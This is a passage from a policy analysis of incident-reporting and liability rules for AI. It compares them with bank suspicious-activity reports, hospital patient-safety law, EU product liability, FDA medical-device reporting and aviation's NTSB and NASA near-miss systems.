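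The annual defense bill offered a faster route than a separate law. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in it (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, and a week later, on 22 July, the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Congress had still not released the final text on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so it was unclear whether it would contain an exemption. If it does not, and Congress does not pass the separate July bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce that bill.

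## Liability and secrecy rules that protect a company that reports

Even if Congress lets AI developers warn one another about faults, an injured person's lawyer can still ask to see the warning. Suppose the chatbot company in the earlier example learns in March that its product has told a user to stop taking blood-pressure pills. An engineer writes a report, but the company postpones the repair. In May the same fault leads the woman in Ohio to stop taking her heart medicine, and she collapses. The March report may be the best evidence in her lawsuit.

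### How a record becomes evidence

In a negligence case, the woman must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The March report makes the injury foreseeable, and a jury may ask what the company did for two months. In many American product-liability cases, a company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that it knew or should have known about. If it knew and carried on regardless, a jury may punish it by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

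Monitoring software creates the same kind of record. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

A company has a legal reason to write less down, because a plaintiff can use a dated report to prove what the company knew. Without one, the plaintiff usually needs expert witnesses to show what the company should have known. Staying ignorant doesn't fully protect the company, since a jury can still hold it liable for a danger that a careful company would have found, and a court can penalise it for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit. US evidence law slightly reduces the incentive to avoid records, because a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was at fault. However, several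 federal appeals courts have refused to extend that rule to the investigation behind the repair.

### Six kinds of protection

Legislators can reduce these risks in at least six ways, and people often call all of them "safe harbors". In the table, the company has reported the Ohio woman's collapse to a regulator, and she is suing.

| Protection | What it does for the company | What the woman can still do |
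|---|---|---|
| Immunity for disclosing | Blocks lawsuits over the act of reporting, such as a claim that the report revealed her private messages | Sue over the medical advice, and use the report as evidence |
| Bar on use as evidence | Keeps the report out of the trial, and under some laws out of her lawyer's hands | Prove the same facts from her conversation, the company's logs and its engineers' testimony |
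| No-admission rule | Stops the court from treating the report as a confession of fault | Use the report to show what the company knew and when |
| Leniency in enforcement | Reduces or cancels the regulator's penalty | Sue for compensation, using all the evidence |
| Preservation of legal privilege | Lets the company show its lawyers' advice to the regulator and still withhold it from everyone else | Question witnesses about the facts behind the advice |
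| Exemption from public-records requests | Stops the agency from releasing the report to anyone who asks | Demand the company's own copy through the court |

A company that fears a lawsuit over its product gains most from a rule that keeps its report out of evidence. Immunity for disclosing information helps much less, because a user who says an AI system's advice harmed them would sue mainly over the advice. Under a no-admission rule, like the one for US medical-device reports, the company can argue that it reported out of caution, but a plaintiff can still use the report to show when the company knew of the problem.

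A company that reports its own violation sometimes gets leniency only if the law did not require it to look for the violation. Under a policy from 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The policy excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring that the law already requires.

Legal privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to say what a model did merely because she told the company's lawyer. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company gives up the privilege if it shows the lawyer's analysis to a government agency. A statute can reverse that rule, which would make it safer for companies to give regulators their most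 candid analyses.

### Bank reports: the same immunity with or without a duty

US banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, which can require them to do so. Subsection (g)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318* (2017) protects a bank from being sued over a "voluntary disclosure of any possible violation of law" to a government agency, or over a report it was required to make. The protection covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts. The government can still take action against a bank that has itself broken the law.

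*Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico*, a 2003 ruling by the federal appeals court in Boston (available on FindLaw), shows how far this immunity can reach. Palmer Stoutt, a businessman, deposited a $300,000 cheque from an account without enough money to cover it. He sent the $300,000 to a broker and lost it in an apparent scam. The bank reported suspected fraud to the FBI, which arrested Stoutt. A grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. Stoutt sued the bank for defamation and malicious prosecution, among other things.

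The Boston court ruled for the bank, holding that the statute covers reports of possible violations "even if not tied to any legal mandate" and that the immunity extended to the bank's later answers to the FBI. It also declined to require good faith from the bank. *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision?* (2018) explains that federal courts have disagreed about the scope of the immunity. The appeals court in Atlanta required good faith in 1997, but the one in New York rejected that condition in 1999. The Boston court sided with New York partly because Congress had removed a good-faith requirement from the bill before passing it. The judges accepted that some people would have no remedy for a careless or malicious report, but pointed out that the government can still punish deliberate lies.

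The banking law also protects secrecy. ProPublica's *31 USC 5318(g)(3)* lists the provision among the laws federal agencies have used to refuse public-records requests. Treasury rules keep the bank's report out of private lawsuits, but not the transactions and documents the bank based it on.

This statute is good evidence that a law can grant immunity for reports it doesn't require. It can't show how many reports banks would file if reporting were only permitted, because many of their reports are compulsory. It is also an imperfect model for AI incidents, since a bank usually reports a customer's conduct rather than its own. An AI company that warns the police about a dangerous user is in a similar position, and the same immunity would protect it if the user sued, but it would do little for a company that reports its own chatbot's bad advice.

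### Hospital reports: a duty can remove protection

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects voluntary reports more strongly than compulsory ones. Congress passed it after the Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. The Act works as follows:

1. A hospital collects and analyses information about errors in a separate internal system.
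2. It sends the results to a patient safety organization, a body that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has approved for this purpose.
3. The organization compares reports from many hospitals and advises them on how to prevent similar errors.
4. The Act makes this "patient safety work product" confidential and keeps it out of almost all legal proceedings. A hospital can share it in the ways the Act permits without losing the protection.

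The Act doesn't protect medical records or other original records. It also doesn't protect records that a hospital prepares to meet an outside legal duty, according to HHS's guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016). HHS was concerned that some providers were misusing the Act. Some appeared to keep legally required records only in the protected system and then refuse to disclose them. Others appeared to copy such records into the system and destroy the originals.

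The Kentucky Supreme Court applied this boundary to two documents about the same fall in *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (Justice Bisig, 2025). Jones, a hospital patient, fell on her way to the bathroom and broke her hip. Because of her illness, she couldn't remember the fall. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page analysis of the causes. The court let Jones have the report because a state regulation required hospitals to track incidents. It denied her the entire analysis, including the facts in it, because the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organization. The court noted that she could still question staff and request other documents.

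The third premise of the argument for legal duties is that the law protects disclosures it requires. Here the opposite happened. The hospital lost its protection for the report because Kentucky required it to keep a record of incidents, even though it didn't have to send the report to the state.

Legislators can avoid this result. As HHS notes, Maine requires hospitals to report certain serious events along with an analysis of their causes, and state law makes the reports confidential and privileged. An AI statute could likewise combine a duty to report with a bar on using the report as evidence, but it would have to do so expressly.

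### The dispute over where hospitals keep their records

Florida voters amended the state's constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, including incidents that injured other people. Jean Charles used this right in a lawsuit over a severe neurological injury to his sister. Southern Baptist Hospital gave him the reports it had to file with the state but withheld other incident reports, claiming they were patient safety work product.

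In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled for Charles in an opinion by Justice Pariente. It held that the federal Act did not protect such reports, because state law required the hospital to keep them and gave patients a right to see them. Otherwise, the court reasoned, hospitals could decide what evidence patients would see by choosing where to store it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Baker Donelson, *Peer Review Not Protected*). An Illinois appeals court later rejected Florida's view, holding that the Act overrides state laws that give work product less protection (Henry, *Hospital incident reports at risk of discovery in Illinois*).

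The federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled more narrowly in 2024. Tara Loux, a surgeon who had lost her job after making errors, wanted the hospital's files on doctors who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered disclosure because the hospital used the files for more than reporting to a patient safety organization. Judge Brasher (2024), in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, held that the Act doesn't require protected files to serve only that purpose, and told the trial judge to reconsider. The hospital had met its state reporting duties with separate documents outside the protected database. The court distinguished *Charles* because Loux had no right to the files under state law.

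These rulings encourage hospitals to keep two sets of records, which HHS also recommends. But courts still disagree about which records are protected. Even in Florida, an appeals court has protected a hospital's report on a visitor's fall, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital’s Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023). New York's first appellate decision on the Act ordered disclosure, as Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) reports. Engineers deciding what to write after an AI incident would need a clearer rule.

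### Europe's new right to a company's evidence

European law will soon make it easier for injured people to obtain companies' internal records. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A business that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

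Liability without fault makes the company's knowledge less important, because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. She must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The French woman whose chatbot told her to stop taking her heart medicine could use the directive's evidence rules like this:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, which Mondaq's *Defective by Design* identifies as the condition for disclosure. A copy of the conversation and her medical records might be enough.
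2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs and similar complaints. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The company can try to prove otherwise.
4. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. She must first show that what she wants the court to presume is likely, and the company can again respond.

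The directive has no special protection for incident reports. A company therefore gains less by hiding an incident from a regulator, since an injured person may get the same file through a court. But a company can't disclose a record it never made, so these rules also give it a reason to record less. A duty to keep logs, unlike a duty to share existing ones, would counter that incentive. Each court order also benefits one claimant in one case, so it doesn't give regulators or researchers a continuing supply of data.

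The directive also leaves out some harms. It probably does not cover the harm to a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her name. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules for claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

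### Can a company buy immunity by confessing?

Critics of liability shields fear that a company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it. If reporting cancelled the victim's claim, the company would have less reason to prevent the accident, and the victim would bear the loss. Senator Ted Kennedy raised a related concern when Congress debated the Patient Safety Act. In a speech that Pariente quotes, he said the bill tried not to protect people who had negligently or intentionally harmed patients.

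The usual reply is that the law can protect a report without removing the company's liability for the harm. None of the six protections in the table cancels the Ohio woman's claim over the medical advice. The BayCare ruling also helps injured people, because under it the fact that an incident happened is not privileged, and a hospital that relies on parts of a protected file in its own defence may lose the protection.

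This reply works only if the plaintiff can find the facts elsewhere. Jones had no memory of her fall, and her medical record didn't say where or how it happened, but she could question the caregiver who had been with her. After an AI failure there may be no such witness, and the company may hold the only logs of what its safety filters did. By the time of trial, it may have retired the model. If a shield covers the logs too, the plaintiff can still sue but may have no way to win.

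A better rule would leave original records open to the court, require the company to preserve them, and protect only its later analysis. The Kentucky ruling produced roughly this division. Jones could get a factual report because of a legal duty, but a longer discussion of the causes stayed protected under a voluntary system. If a similar rule covered AI companies, the woman could obtain her conversation, the filter logs and the model version, but not the engineers' debate about what they should have done differently.

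Even this design would sometimes weaken a deserving claim. If the law protected the engineer's analysis from March, the Ohio woman couldn't use it to prove that the company knew about the fault. She could look for the first user's complaint or question the engineer under oath, since HHS notes that witnesses may still testify about what they observed. That would take longer, and memories fade. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how many useful reports it produces, which none of these court rulings measures.

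### What insurers can learn from claims

Liability also creates data, because insurers keep records of the claims they pay. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers combine their records of AI incidents with public information in a shared database. Each entry would describe the system, the harm, the estimated loss and any known cause, with logs or redacted transcripts where possible. The proposal is modelled on the Closed Claims Project in anaesthesiology, which studied pooled malpractice claims and developed safer practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. If hospitals had been immune from lawsuits over the harm itself, the project would have had few claims to study.

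US competition law lets insurers pool this information because the McCarran-Ferguson Act gives them an exemption. According to Trout and colleagues, the main obstacle is competition between insurers, who have historically kept to themselves data that might help them set better prices. Cyber insurers eventually created a common resource, CyberAcuView, so permission to share can lead insurers to pool data, but it may take years.

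Claims data also omit most near misses, since people rarely claim compensation when no injury occurred. Many other cases end in private settlements. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymous database. Insurers would benefit from such a law because it would give them data for setting prices. But the report also acknowledges evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, an admission that is more credible because it reflects badly on the industry.

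California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage. The database entries appeared an average of 170 days late, and 57% of the months studied had no recorded incident. The compulsory reports, combined with figures for miles driven, gave a reliable collision rate. California publishes the collision reports, so it didn't have to promise companies secrecy to get them. However, a crash on a public road is harder to hide than a chatbot's bad advice, which may be known only to the user and the company.

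## Medical devices: mandatory reports and access to patient data

When a medical device fails, sometimes only the patient, the hospital and the manufacturer know about it. US law requires manufacturers, and often hospitals, to report serious failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes most of the reports in its MAUDE database. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes adverse-event reporting among its principles for governing AI. Device manufacturers have had to report since 1984, so researchers have had time to measure how well they comply.

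### Who must report, and by when

The rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The table follows the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
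| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

A manufacturer must report when it has information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, including through user error, even if it hasn't established the cause. It must also keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one, though it can't evaluate a failure that nobody has complained about. This duty goes further than the one US law places on online services, which must report child abuse material they know about but need not look for it.

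Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, according to the history on GovInfo. Government auditors had found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the FDA. Reporting is still voluntary for individual clinicians and patients. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a device-related adverse event, while about 17% had ever reported one. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of surveys and the results varied widely, but it suggests that many events go unreported when reporting is voluntary.

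Incident reports can't establish how often a device fails, so the FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device that is already on sale. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives it this power over moderate- and high-risk devices that meet certain conditions, such as being likely to cause serious harm if they fail. Unlike a privacy exception, which only allows existing records to be released, these orders require the company to carry out a study. In 2012 the FDA issued them for surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. Most manufacturers stopped selling the mesh instead of completing the studies, and in 2019 the FDA ordered the rest to stop selling it.

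The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more information about use. Manufacturers must collect data for as long as a device is in service, and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write regular safety reports. These reports include sales volumes, the estimated number of people using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it.

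### How patient data reach the manufacturer and the FDA

A useful device report often depends on medical records. The main US health-privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), generally bars hospitals, most doctors and health insurers from disclosing a patient's information without written permission. The rule doesn't usually bind device manufacturers, so the main privacy obstacle is getting the information out of the hospital.

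Three exceptions in eCFR's *45 CFR 164.512* can remove that obstacle. *Public Health*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), covers the public-health exceptions.

| Exception | Who may receive the data | Must a law require the disclosure? | How much may the hospital disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law, 164.512(a) | Whoever the law specifies | Yes | What that law requires |
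| Public health authority, 164.512(b)(1)(i) | An agency with legal authority to collect data to prevent disease or injury, such as the FDA | No | Generally the minimum necessary |
| FDA-regulated product, 164.512(b)(1)(iii) | A company responsible for the product | No | Generally the minimum necessary |

Suppose a hospital's AI-enabled heart monitor fails to alert the nurses when a patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous. If the patient dies, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer, and the first exception allows it to include the patient data that the reporting rules require. If a nurse notices in time and the patient comes to no harm, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone, but the third exception still allows it to describe the patient's case to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must then tell the FDA if a repeat of the failure would be likely to kill or seriously injure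 someone.

HHS deliberately separated the third exception from any reporting duty. The exception's original version, published in December 2000, let hospitals send adverse-event data to a company only if the FDA's rules required or directed that company to report it. HHS dropped this condition in August 2002, and Ropes & Gray's *HHS Issues Final Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Regulations* (2002) summarises the broader rule. In December 2002, HHS explained that the exception lets hospitals continue their "voluntary reporting of adverse events". The exception does not cover disclosures for a company's commercial purposes, so a hospital may tell a manufacturer that its cough syrup tastes odd and might be unsafe, but may not supply a list of patients who would prefer another flavour.

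So whether the FDA regulates a product matters more for privacy than whether someone has a duty to report. This weakens the argument that only a duty can open the data, but it also limits what the medical model can do for AI. The FDA generally doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, and if it doesn't regulate the one the Ohio woman used, the third exception doesn't apply. If her cardiologist wanted to tell the chatbot company what happened, he or she would have to get the woman's permission or remove the identifying details. The woman can send the company her own records, since HIPAA doesn't restrict patients, but another patient might be too ill to do so.

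Legislators could fill this gap without requiring doctors to report, by authorising a public health agency to collect data on injuries involving AI. The second exception would then let doctors disclose cases to the agency voluntarily.

When another law requires a disclosure, HIPAA doesn't make hospitals work out the minimum necessary information, which leaves their lawyers less room to object. Unlike the Stored Communications Act, HIPAA also makes an exception for duties under state law. But a duty to report an incident need not reveal who the patient is. The statute behind Part 803, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 360i*, forbids the FDA to require manufacturers to disclose a patient's identity except for specific reasons, such as determining whether a device is safe.

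### Device reports in court

The no-admission rule for device reports lets a company deny that its report concedes any fault. It protects voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones, because the text in OpenJurist's *21 USC 379v* covers any company that "submits or is required to submit" a safety report.

A legal duty to report may still make a report less damaging to the manufacturer in court. MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* describes how manufacturers add disclaimers to their reports, some of which explain that the law requires a report before the company has complete information. A company that reported voluntarily would find it harder to give that explanation.

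Hospitals have stronger protection. A separate provision of the reporting statute keeps a hospital's report out of civil lawsuits between private parties, unless the hospital knew that the report contained false information. Doctors who report voluntarily have the same protection.

A manufacturer that fails to report problems to the FDA can also be sued. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed such a claim, but other federal appeals courts have rejected similar claims because they consider enforcing the reporting rules a matter for the government. These claims, where courts allow them, depend on the legal duty to report, because a manufacturer that skipped an optional report would have broken no reporting rule.

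### Late reports

Most device reports arrive on time, but hundreds of thousands don't. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They analysed 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022:

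- 71% arrived within 30 days.
- 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days.
- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days.
- 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

The study shows that about 600,000 reports were late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group's press summary, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, which includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates.

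Manufacturers were late with about 7% of their death reports and 14% of their malfunction reports. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device, which most needs monitoring, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

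The true figures could be worse, because the manufacturers themselves supplied the dates on which they learned of each event. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays harmed anyone. Weak penalties may contribute to late reporting. Congress allows civil fines for failures to report only if the violation is a significant or knowing departure from the rules, or a risk to public health.

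The duty nevertheless produced more than three million reports on time. About 65% of all the reports concerned malfunctions, many of them near misses. A legal duty can therefore produce many reports of near misses, although the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit them better. The comparison with AI isn't exact, since a faulty pump is easier to define than a conversation that might have ended badly.

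### Reports that the public could not see

For about two decades, the FDA exempted some manufacturers from filing individual reports on certain well-known problems. These manufacturers instead sent the agency periodic summaries, which did not appear in the public MAUDE database. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this separate system since 2016. In 2016, manufacturers publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, but submitted nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions through the separate system.

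The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of about 5.7 million incidents. While it ran, companies still had to report incidents to the regulator, and they did. But a surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen only a tiny fraction of the malfunctions. A duty to inform an agency makes data available to doctors and researchers only if the agency publishes them.

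A newer programme, begun in August 2018, lets eligible manufacturers submit quarterly summaries of malfunctions, which the FDA puts in the public database. The summaries save companies work, but grouping events can remove detail that an investigator needs.

### What reports about AI devices leave out

The FDA had authorised 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. It found only 943 reports, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them.

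Many of those reports lacked basic facts, more often than reports about medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

Manufacturers couldn't always get the missing details, since a duty on the manufacturer doesn't oblige customers to answer questions. DarioHealth, which makes a blood glucose monitor, wrote in one report that the user had refused to help its staff investigate.

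The report categories can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports recorded deaths, both of people who used DarioHealth's monitor, but according to the text of one report the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other indicated that the device was involved. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after its heart test missed a patient's disease, but later traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers also often record deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so a researcher who counts only the reports labelled "death" will miss some.

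Some AI failures don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. If only 30 of them have the disease, the device is badly wrong. But an 80% chance leaves room for a healthy patient, so a doctor who sees one may have nothing to report. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes for all 100 patients would reveal the problem, and that requires usage data as well as incident data.

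Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use their devices. They also propose checks on whether a device treats similar patients alike. Such a duty would cover gradual changes in performance that never trigger an incident report.

Most AI devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found MAUDE reports for 52 devices, and neither reports nor notices for 826. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and 22 of those had no matching report or notice.

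Anyone who relied on these databases for warning signs would have found none for about half of the recalled devices. This doesn't prove that manufacturers broke the law, because a company can discover a defect itself and recall a device before the defect causes a reportable event. Ren and colleagues also matched records by manufacturer and device names, which could miss some records.

### Counting use as well as failures

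The most important omission is how often people use each device. DarioHealth's monitor had 275 reports and a hospital alert system had two, but Babic and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from these totals which is safer. The manufacturer with more reports may have more customers or be more diligent about reporting.

This problem also affects devices without AI. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices for treating irregular heartbeats, could not calculate how often complications occurred because MAUDE doesn't record the number of procedures. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* compared the reports with yearly US sales figures obtained from the manufacturer. Sales are a reasonable substitute for use when each patient needs one product, but they would be a poor one for software that a hospital buys once and runs every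 day.

An editorial published alongside Everhart and colleagues' study called for active surveillance, in which investigators look for problems in routine health records without waiting for someone to report them. The FDA already does this for medicines through a system called Sentinel, which Congress told it to build in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and arrange them in a common format. A query then works like this:

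1. The FDA chooses a question, such as how many people who started taking a drug later had a serious bleed.
2. The system's coordinating centre turns the question into a computer program and sends it to the participating organisations.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns results, usually totals, without handing over its full set of patient files.
4. The centre combines the results for the FDA.

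The answer includes the number of people who took the drug, so the FDA can calculate a rate. This helped when the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding among people taking dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. A Sentinel analysis published in 2012 found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. Doctors may have been reporting more bleeds because dabigatran was new. But in 2014 a larger FDA study of older patients found more major bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, though less bleeding in the brain.

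Sentinel's data partners take part voluntarily under contracts, and HIPAA's public-health exception allows them to share patient data with the FDA when a query requires it. Permission and funding have been enough for Sentinel, but the insurers that take part don't make the drugs they are asked about, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. An AI company that ran a regulator's query on its own chat logs would be checking its own product, and might decline to take part or interpret the question narrowly. A duty to run the query, with inspections to check the results, would address that conflict of interest. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model is closer to an insurer's position, though it may not want to upset an important customer.

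Sentinel has worked less well for devices, because insurance claims usually identify the procedure but not the exact device. In 2017 Congress told the FDA to set up or continue pilot projects to monitor devices through electronic health data. Manufacturers' participation was voluntary. The FDA's authority to run new projects under that provision ended in October 2022.

AI companies have the opposite problem. Their logs can show which version of a model someone used and what it said, but rarely what happened to the user afterwards. A query could count how many people a chatbot told to stop taking heart medicine. A regulator would have to link those conversations to hospital records to learn how many of those people collapsed, and the records probably don't mention a chatbot.

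## Aviation: mandatory accident reports and protected voluntary data

Device manufacturers must report many malfunctions that hurt nobody. US aviation law requires reports of accidents and some serious incidents, but much of the information about near misses comes from voluntary reports.

The voluntary system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. Approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

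### What operators must report

An aircraft's operator, such as an airline, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, if someone dies or is seriously injured or if the aircraft is badly damaged. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* also requires immediate notice of some serious incidents, including an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls and an airliner landing on the wrong runway. After an accident, the operator has 10 days to file a written report. It must keep its records of the event, including internal memos and any analysis that reflects badly on it, until the NTSB allows it to discard them.

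The list does not include descending too low and narrowly missing a mountain, so if a crew repeated the 1974 near miss today, these rules would not require the airline to notify the NTSB.

International rules set a similar pattern for investigations. They appear in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) requires the following:

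- The country where an accident happens must investigate it or arrange for another country or a regional body to do so.
- The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, which may itself have made mistakes.
- Investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence.
- The investigation must aim only to prevent accidents, and must be separate from any proceedings to assign blame.

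Countries must also investigate serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kg. Under the annex, a serious incident differs from an accident "only in the result", which is a good reason to study both.

The investigating country should publish its final report within 12 months if possible, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association IATA and the pilots' federation IFALPA. Some countries publish late or never. The law firm DAC Beachcroft attributes this partly to conflicts of interest, for example when a state body operated the aircraft or controlled the airspace. Under changes that ICAO (2026) approved in March, a country in that position may invite outside observers or hand over the investigation. The changes apply from November 2028.

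### What a court may use

Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' own analysis for any purpose other than the investigation. A national authority can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

The US statute on GovInfo bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* limits this bar to the report containing the Board's conclusions, such as the probable cause. Courts may admit the investigators' separate factual reports.

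The NTSB must publish the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but may not publish the recording. Someone who is suing can get the recording only if a judge listens to it in private and decides that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then restrict its use to that case.

These rules support the premise that the law can protect disclosures it requires. Operators must give investigators the recordings, but Congress still protected the recordings. This is a better model for an AI reporting law than the Patient Safety Act, under which a hospital can lose protection for a record because the law requires that record.

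### Reporting a near miss to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from taking part, so it asked NASA to receive the reports, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

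Suppose a pilot today descends too early, like the crew of Flight 514, but clears the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens if the pilot reports it:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of the event. Part of the form, called the identification strip, carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA can alert the people able to fix it without naming the pilot.
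3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp, which proves that the pilot reported, and keeps no copy.
4. NASA removes other identifying details, adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

Reports about accidents and crimes get different treatment. NASA sends them to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

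The FAA may still learn about the low approach from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all these conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
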